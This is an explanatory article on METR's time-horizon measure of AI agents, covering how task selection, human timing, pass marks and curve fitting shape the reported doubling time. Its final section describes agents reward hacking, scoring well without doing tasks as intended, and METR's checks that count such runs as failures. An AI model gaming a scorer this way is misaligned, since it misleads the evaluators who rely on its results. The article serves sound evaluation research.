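# How task selection and curve fitting shape the doubling time of AI time horizons

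## What a time horizon is and how a doubling time is read from it

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, measures what AI systems can do when they work on their own. Since March 2025 it has expressed that ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR plots the horizon of each leading system against its release date, and people widely quote the trend's doubling time as the pace of AI progress. The *New York Times* has likened the chart to Moore's law, but a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The estimate depends on which tasks METR picked, whom it timed and what curves it fitted.

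### Why METR turned to human time

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which a system earns a percentage score. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein described how benchmarks usually become saturated. Systems score badly at first, then developers improve them until they reach 100%, or whatever lower ceiling the errors in the benchmark impose. After that, the benchmark can't be used to distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. Saturation can take as little as a year or two. GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that Rein worked on, came out in late 2023 and was close to saturation by the time of the interview.

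When models saturate a benchmark, researchers move to a harder one, and the percentage scores on the two have no common unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted to compare GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019, with the agents of 2025, but no single percentage score could do that. GPT-3 scored zero on every task in their collection that takes a person a minute or more, and they entered a zero for the weaker GPT-2 without running it, so a score on those tasks would rank the two as equals. On tasks easy enough to separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, a 2025 agent has little room to improve. Before this work, Rein said, researchers compared benchmarks from different years by judging how much harder the new ones looked. Kwa and colleagues also object that researchers often build benchmarks from questions the best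 current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people.

All these problems can be put on one scale by how long they take a person. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script that converts data between two formats takes about an hour, and speeding up a stock-trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours. Richard Ngo suggested in 2023 that AI ability could be described this way, and reading tests have long done something similar by tying a pupil's ability to an outside scale of texts. The main rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers a wider range of tasks because it combines many benchmarks into one number, but its points have no meaning outside the index.

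METR measures tasks by how long they take people, whereas benchmark developers had mostly looked for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. By 2025 models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight, and Rein wanted a measure that would capture those failures. METR times only people who already have the relevant expertise, so that the expertise a task requires doesn't count towards its length. Rein tentatively suggested that the length is then closer to the number of actions the task requires. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that a time horizon treats tasks as equal when most people would call one harder. For example, multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving an easy differential equation take about the same few minutes for people who know how, but most would call the second harder. Rein agreed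 that difficulty for people is also important, but defended the horizon as a measure of something else.

### The measurement in five steps

A METR task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. An agent is an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its work loop. The procedure of Kwa and colleagues is as follows.

1. Collect tasks. The original suite held 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ranged from about a second of human work to 30 hours. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault, is the kind of thing it has in mind.

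2. Time humans. METR pays baseliners, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that stops one very slow person from dominating. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Where METR lacks reliable timings it uses estimates.

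3. Run agents. Each agent tries each task several times, about eight in the original paper, and each try counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark meant to match human performance.

4. Fit a curve for each AI model. Agents succeed less often as human time grows, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve fitted to success against the logarithm of human time. The human time at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's 50% horizon. The point at which it passes through 80% is the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

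5. Fit a line across models. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model, and draws the best-fitting straight line through the points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian state the fourth step in general form. Let p(t) be an agent's chance of success on a task drawn at random from those in some population that take a person time t. If p(t) always falls as t grows, then for any success rate q, the agent's q-horizon is the one human time at which p(t) = q. This definition depends on the population of tasks but not on the logistic curve, which is just one way to estimate p. An agent's horizon differs from one population to another, so "the time horizon of GPT-5" is shorthand for its horizon on METR's kind of task.

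Release dates are used only in the fifth step. Nothing in the first four steps makes newer models have longer horizons, let alone makes horizons grow by a constant factor each year. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding, even though they dispute how METR estimates the horizons.

The arithmetic of the last step is short. Write H for the horizon and D for the release date in months. The line is

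log₂ H = a + b·D

A rise of one in log₂ H is a doubling of H, so b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b months. For example, suppose three hypothetical agents released in January 2024, July 2024 and January 2025 have horizons of 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The horizon doubles twice in twelve months, so the slope b is 2/12 and the doubling time is six months.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

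### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long a task takes a human, which measures the task's difficulty. The agent's own running time is not part of the calculation. People most often misread the figure as how long the agent can work unattended, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its measurements, devotes much of its length to correcting misreadings. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. An agent that has been running for ten hours may just be slow, so its running time does not show a ten-hour horizon.

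An agent with a two-hour horizon also cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with explicit success criteria that a program can check and no need to consult colleagues or clients. The two hours refers to the time a newcomer would take. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project, who will often need far longer than someone who has maintained the same code for years. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

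The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, and a model can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone who needs dependable work will care more about the 80% horizon, which in the original paper was four to six times shorter. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

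### Why the horizons can be wrong and the doubling time right

A single horizon can be very uncertain. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few tasks that long and the human times for many of those are guesses. Kwa and colleagues had already written that they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any particular model, because the errors are shared across models. Tasks with the same human time vary a great deal in how hard agents find them, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every agent's horizon.

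Suppose METR had overstated all human times by a factor of two, so that the invented agents' true horizons are 15 minutes, 30 minutes and one hour. The doubling time is still six months, because halving every H lowers a but doesn't change b. If the error instead affects only the newest agent, whose true horizon is one hour rather than two, the fitted doubling time rises from six months to twelve. If that agent's true horizon were four hours, the doubling time would fall to four months. More generally, if a flaw turns each horizon H into c·Hᵏ, the constant c has no effect on the doubling time, but the doubling time is divided by k.

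Some choices change the horizons but barely affect the doubling time, while others affect both. Moving from the 50% to the 80% horizon cuts the horizons to between a quarter and a sixth of their length, but Kwa and colleagues found that it changes the doubling time only from 207 days to 204. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's human times in several ways. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the human times for long tasks are too short, so the newest agents' horizons are too low and the true trend line is steeper than the fitted one. Changing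 the task suite can also change the slope. When METR (2026) remeasured models on an enlarged suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, and METR called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

The slope of the trend line affects forecasts far more than its height. Kwa and colleagues used the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. So for each choice in the five steps, from the selection of tasks to the final line, we need to distinguish how far it moves a single horizon from whether it moves the horizons of early, weak agents and recent, strong ones by the same factor,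 which would leave the doubling time unchanged.

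## Choosing tasks that span the range of human completion times

The tasks METR picks determine which models' time horizons it can measure, and how precisely. A task helps locate an agent's horizon only if humans take about that long to complete it, because the agent nearly always passes much shorter tasks and nearly always fails much longer ones. Horizons grew from seconds to hours between 2019 and 2025, so METR needed tasks across that whole range, which it took from three collections.

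### The original 170 tasks

Most of the longer tasks, 97 of them, came from HCAST, a set of software tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. Its tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Fixing a subtle fault in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes an expert several hours. HCAST groups similar tasks into families, such as making a three-by-three crossword and making a five-by-five one.

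RE-Bench contributed seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and METR counts each as an eight-hour task. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

METR wrote the other 66 tasks itself and called them SWAA, for "software atomic actions". Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is credentials.txt. Others involve sending an alert to the right team, completing one word of code or doing a small sum.

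METR's published task data give the following counts.

| Human time | Tasks | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | SWAA |
| 1 minute to 1 hour, or 4 to 8 hours | 76 | HCAST |
| 1 to 2 hours | 8 | HCAST |
| 2 to 4 hours | 6 | HCAST |
| 8 hours or more | 14 | RE-Bench and HCAST, about half each |

The suite has few tasks that take humans between 15 seconds and four minutes, a range of about four doublings. Most SWAA tasks take two to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons in that range.

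### Why METR wrote tasks that take a few seconds

METR first tried leaving out the short tasks. It measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on only HCAST and RE-Bench and got a doubling time of about six months, but only two models were from 2023 and the error bars were very wide. With the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. An even earlier plot used HCAST tasks and a few models released within six months of each other. When METR extended that trend by twelve months, the 95% confidence interval for the horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years.

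Including older models would extend the trend line further back in time, but METR could not estimate their horizons from HCAST alone. Fitting a curve to a model's results requires both successes and failures, and GPT-3 had no successes on HCAST. On SWAA, GPT-2 passed 40% of tasks, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%, which was enough to estimate a horizon for each. Models from GPT-4 onwards pass 97% or more, so SWAA has little influence on their horizons.

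SWAA is a crude benchmark. Many of its questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model guessing at random gets a quarter of them right. One of the paper's authors has said that Claude wrote many of the tasks. In a later note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa rates SWAA below some easy existing benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But he argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same.

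We can check this with a line through two points, GPT-2 and OpenAI's o3, which came out a little over six years apart. If GPT-2's horizon is half a second and o3's is 110 minutes, the horizon doubles 13.7 times, or once every 165 days. If GPT-2's horizon is three seconds, it doubles 11.1 times, or once every 203 days. A sixfold error in the first point therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth, and by somewhat less when the line also has to fit the models in between. METR's data without SWAA covered two years and five doublings, or one every 146 days. If the earliest horizon in that data were six times longer, only 2.4 doublings would remain and the doubling time would be about 300 days.

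*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an accidental example of this problem. The contributor worried that models might have seen some tasks in training, and repeated METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR had classed as fully private. This moved the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks to 2039, about a decade later than with the full suite. One of the METR paper's authors replied that this had removed nearly all the statistical power. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left, which widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. None of the 32 was easy enough for models before GPT-4, so the release dates covered a third of the original range, which triples the error in the slope. Together, these effects widen the error bars about sevenfold. When the contributor put SWAA back in, the forecast was only half a year later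 than with all the tasks.

### What a thin band does to a single horizon

A wide range of task lengths makes the estimated trend more stable, but the precision of an individual agent's horizon depends mostly on having tasks close to that horizon in length. If an agent passes every task under one hour and fails every task over four hours, and the suite has no tasks in between, any horizon from one to four hours fits the results equally well. That range covers two doublings, or about 260 days of progress at METR's figure of 131 days per doubling for models since 2023 on its enlarged suite.

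GPT-3.5 passed 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon lies somewhere between the two sets, where there are few tasks, and the fitted curve largely determines where. The same problem arises at the top of the range when an agent passes nearly every task. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

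A few tasks in the gap are not enough to measure an agent's success rate precisely. GPT-5 always passed or always failed most of the tasks near its horizon, so running it again on the same task often adds no information. Suppose an agent always passes half of all possible tasks of a certain length and always fails the rest. Its score will typically be off by 20 percentage points if METR picks six of these tasks at random and by 13 if it picks 14, and only adding more tasks can reduce this error.

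The tasks also have to get harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's enlarged suite, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. So an agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### "How to game the METR plot"

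In 2025 the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, through a range where the original suite has 14 tasks. The pseudonymous blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed this out and argued that people were drawing conclusions about AI timelines, investments and the race between the US and China from far too little data.

A few tasks can noticeably change a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole fitted curve. According to shash42, most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills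 because they are dangerous. If so, the 59-minute estimate partly reflects a safety policy.

shash42 also argues that developers could use public information to raise their models' horizons. METR keeps most of the tasks private, but an appendix to the HCAST paper describes each one, in order of length. Most tasks in the relevant range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could generate training data on those topics or buy it from a vendor, and because the range has so few tasks, passing one or two more would raise the horizon noticeably. shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Developers have good commercial reasons to train for the same skills, and OpenAI has openly done so with its Codex models.

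If each generation of models has received more of this training, it has raised recent horizons more than older ones. The measured doubling time would then be too short to describe AI progress in general, though the gains in those skills would still be real.

shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was close to a tautology. Using only each model's overall score, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope for the curve, shash42 could reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks a model had passed. The reason is easy to see if we imagine tasks spread evenly over the logarithm of human time from one second to 16 hours. That range contains about 16 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon adds about six percentage points to the score. One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5, with an overall score of 75%, had about three times the horizon of o3, with 66%. That is roughly what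 the six-point rule predicts, and the commenter doubted that the newer model was three times as capable in any ordinary sense.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't come from the logistic curve. The employee had replaced the curve with a deliberately silly alternative and still got exponential growth, although some of the fits were bad and the error bars became huge. The employee attributed the trend to the combination of tasks spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and a roughly steady rise in models' raw scores. The steady rise is a fact about AI that could have been otherwise, and if scores had stalled for a year, horizons would have stalled too. As another commenter put it, whether a model that solves one more task continues the trend depends on when it comes out.

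shash42 had also complained that human time predicts success well only because of the SWAA tasks. Another commenter reran that analysis without them. The average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 in the original, but human time now explained only 51% of the variation between tasks instead of 83%. One of the paper's authors answered that this is what a shorter range does to any real relationship. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, however well it predicted success in general. METR had added SWAA partly to make this test possible, since the short tasks would have weakened the correlation if models had not been better at them.

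Nobody from METR disputed that there were too few tasks. The same author was already planning a post on how people misread time horizons, with the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of the list. Some commenters defended the chart by citing its six years of data. Those data support the long-run doubling time, but shash42 was mainly criticizing what people inferred about 2025, and the older data help little there. Judgments about whether progress sped up that year, or which of two new models is ahead, still depend on a few dozen long tasks.

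### How METR estimates the uncertainty

METR puts a number on this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It treats its own tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have used, and repeatedly draws random samples from them:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
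3. Within each of those tasks, draw from the agent's attempts.
4. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval excludes the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of the results. They draw whole families first because an agent that can make the small crossword can probably make the larger one, and treating the two results as independent would make the interval too narrow. They also weight each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

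The interval therefore shows how far the horizon might have moved if METR had chosen different tasks of the same kind. METR originally reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human completion times, or for kinds of task that the suite lacks, which resampling can't add. Its upper limit depends heavily on the number of long tasks. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

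In a research note for METR, Barry (2026) compared the sources of uncertainty in time horizon estimates and concluded that the choice of tasks matters most. It often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, whereas changing the shape of the fitted curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 35% at most. Even the enlarged suite has only about 230 tasks, which range in length from one second to more than 20 hours and also differ in topic and messiness. The most common type of task at a given length therefore has a lot of influence on the estimates for models whose horizons are near that length.

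Errors from the choice of tasks largely cancel out of the doubling time, except between the oldest models and the rest, because their horizons depend on different tasks. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on SWAA, while those of later models depend almost entirely on HCAST and RE-Bench. Barry found that dropping SWAA changes recent horizons by less than 10%. If the HCAST tasks were unusually hard for their length, they would lower only the later models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues do report a sudden drop in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. But even if this extra difficulty halved the horizon of every model from GPT-4 onwards, the doubling time would be only about 9% too long, because the two-point line from GPT-2 to o3 spans nearly 13 doublings and would lose just one.

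### Public and private tasks

The problems and solutions for about 15% of the enlarged suite are public, although METR asks developers not to train on them. The public tasks are one SWAA task, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. If models had memorised the solutions, leaving these tasks out should lower their horizons. Barry tried this and found that most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

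Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a useful chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

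Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks reward making something run faster or score higher, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other such tasks. Barry suspects the scores are legitimate and the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. The comparison can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because leaving out the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, and with it one type of work and five of the 31 longest tasks.

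At 131 days per doubling, a 40% fall in a model's time horizon equals about three months of progress. Other models' horizons barely changed, so the fall would also slightly flatten the end of the trend. Their stability is reasonable evidence against widespread memorising of solutions. It does not address shash42's worry about training on the same topics, since METR has also published descriptions of the private HCAST tasks.

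### Choosing tasks by how hard they look for AI

Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that choosing them this way could still introduce a selection bias.

Suppose METR is writing hour-long tasks in early 2024 and leaves out the ones that current models already pass. The remaining tasks are harder for AI than the average hour-long task, so the measured horizons of 2024 models are too short. For models two years later, the same tasks may be no harder than others of that length, so those models' measured horizons would be about right. If the true doubling time is seven months, horizons double 3.4 times in two years. If selection halves the measured horizons at the start and doesn't change those at the end, METR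 will measure 4.4 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. Selection among the longest tasks may have a similar effect. If METR leaves out those that look hopeless for AI even two years ahead, the remaining tasks will be easier for AI than is typical for their length. Later models' measured horizons will then be too long, which also makes progress look faster than it was.

The bias may be smaller here than in many benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues say that HCAST's designers mostly aimed for realistic tasks that require economically useful skills, and did not try to make them as hard as possible for people or AI. METR wrote the SWAA tasks without running any model on them, then dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them. Model performance therefore did not affect the choice of tasks used to estimate the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

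Horizons doubled every 172 days on HCAST and RE-Bench alone from 2023 to 2025, compared with every 207 days since 2019 on the full suite, which includes SWAA. Selection that biased the HCAST results should produce this kind of difference, but so would a real acceleration in AI progress, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Another hint is that the enlarged suite of January 2026 shows a steeper trend, as this kind of selection would produce. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributes this to updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. That doesn't show that anyone picked tasks that particular models would fail. All 73 additions were HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original paper and that later passed its quality checks. METR also repaired or removed dozens of old tasks. To rule out the bias, METR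 would have to define the population of tasks it wants to measure and sample from it without looking at what models can do.

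## Choosing the kind of work and what counts as success

METR takes its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses a program to check whether the agent succeeded. Developers train their models on similar work, so a time horizon probably overstates what AI can do on other kinds of tasks. It is harder to tell whether the doubling time is also too short for those tasks.

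### Why the tasks are mostly software

In the AXRP interview, Rein gave three reasons for the focus on software. METR worries most about catastrophic risks that depend on AI being good at software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also concentrate on these fields, so METR is measuring the skills they want to improve. And a program can check code far more easily than it can judge a summary or a short story.

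Rein accepted that this focus overstates how good models are at everything else. But if the training methods are general, developers could apply them to other work once it is profitable, and results in software would be an early sign of progress elsewhere. It is unclear how much carries over. In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Kwa reports that horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

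HCAST includes only tasks that can be done by typing commands, without a mouse. METR also makes the tasks self-contained, so neither the agent nor the baseliner needs the background knowledge an employee picks up on a project. This keeps the comparison between them fair and lets METR hire outsiders and time them on the tasks, but it leaves out much of what makes real jobs hard.

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real work:

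- Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgement.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It rarely has to ration a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

METR made the tasks forgiving partly to save money, since it has to pay for failed human attempts too.

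### Tasks that could also train a model

Any task that a program can score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer has a model attempt many such tasks and adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that passed more likely. Kwa therefore thinks it is hard to make automatically scored tasks that completely avoid overstating real-world performance. To do so, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

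This kind of training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

A gap of this kind may or may not affect the doubling time. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours on automatically scored tasks and one hour on other work. If both horizons double every six months, the other work stays 18 months behind, and METR's doubling time is right for both. If the horizon on other work doubles only once a year, the gap grows from eightfold to 32-fold in two years, and METR's doubling time is half the correct figure for that work.

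Reinforcement learning could also speed up the trend only temporarily. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to carry out long sequences of actions may explain the faster growth since 2024. This could be a one-time boost from easy gains, but they think such training will more likely keep growth above the earlier trend. Rein listed as open questions how much recent progress comes from verifiable rewards and how well it generalises to messier tasks. The answers may depend partly on whether AI models can grade messy work well enough to replace the scoring programs in training.

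### How much worse agents do on messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences within their own suite. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder for AI, such as a changing environment, a limited resource, no way to check the answer while working, and instructions that an agent can follow literally without achieving their purpose. Two contractors and a researcher marked which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of properties was the task's messiness score.

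The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, writing a good research paper would score an estimated 9 to 15.

Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, roughly as much as doubling a task's length. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. If success falls off with task length at the same rate in both halves, equal gains mean that horizons grew by the same factor, so messiness would shorten the horizons without changing the doubling time.

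This is decent evidence that models aren't improving only on the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about real work, because even the messier half is tidy compared with writing a research paper. The comparison also can't test the argument about reinforcement learning, since a program scores every task in both halves.

The list of properties is itself biased, because Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they thought would be hard for the models of the time. It may therefore exaggerate how much messiness matters in general, and may fit much older or newer models less well. One of their experiments shows how difficult it is to predict what will be hard for a model. In a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. Baseliners then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but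 o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name from the instructions, didn't find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

### When people judge the work instead of a program

Testing automatic scoring directly requires a person to review what the agents produce. Kwa and colleagues did this on a small scale with six real tasks from METR's own code. The code's maintainers scored each result from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (usable as is). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did about as well as their results on the main suite predicted when task length was measured by the time an outsider would need. Maintainers are much faster, and their times predicted the results badly. The easiest task for maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them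 less than five minutes, but the models never fully succeeded at it in about 30 attempts.

A later test found a large gap between automatic and human scoring. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 jobs from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the jobs to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored the results with tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent, which had not seen these tests, passed them 38% of the time, about the rate expected of a model with a one-hour horizon. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

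Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent had done a useful part of the job, but partial success doesn't count toward a time horizon.

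METR could not calculate a horizon under human review because there were no successes, and it could not measure a trend because it tested only one model. The two projects have unusually high standards, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary software work. METR thought it possible that models were improving at documentation and code quality as fast as at passing tests, but from a lower starting point.

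METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software that also scores solutions by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests.

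Maintainers also disagree about what counts as good code. METR therefore mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

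The evidence about the rate of progress is much weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this result depends on which models and projects METR includes. The ranges below are one standard error.

| Data included | Average gap in score (points) | Slower progress under human review (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
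| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |

In scikit-learn, scores from maintainers rose faster than scores from tests. The two kinds of score differ in level in every row, but METR calls the evidence for a difference in trend weak.

Slower growth in percentage points would not necessarily mean a longer doubling time either. Suppose maintainers accept five-eighths of the solutions that pass the tests, however long the task is. An agent then has to pass the tests 80% of the time for half of its work to be accepted, because five-eighths of 80% is 50%. Its 50% horizon under human review is therefore the same as its 80% horizon under automatic scoring. Human review would shorten the horizon but hardly change the doubling time.

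But if maintainers accept less than half of what passes, the agent has no 50% horizon under human review, however good it becomes at passing tests. That horizon would then depend entirely on whether its code quality improves. There is some sign of improvement, as most of the progress METR saw between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Neither study shows what models could do with feedback. Human developers usually revise their code after a review, but the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

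### Pass marks and cheating

Horizons on METR's own suite also depend on using a pass mark for tasks with graded scores. When Kwa and colleagues used the scores themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match a person half the time. They think using the scores directly would also exaggerate the growth rate, since longer tasks more often have graded scores and recent models would benefit most.

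An agent can also pass by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. METR uses keywords, AI models and manual checks to search the records of each run for signs of this. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. METR counts cheating as a failure, even if the scoring program gave full marks.

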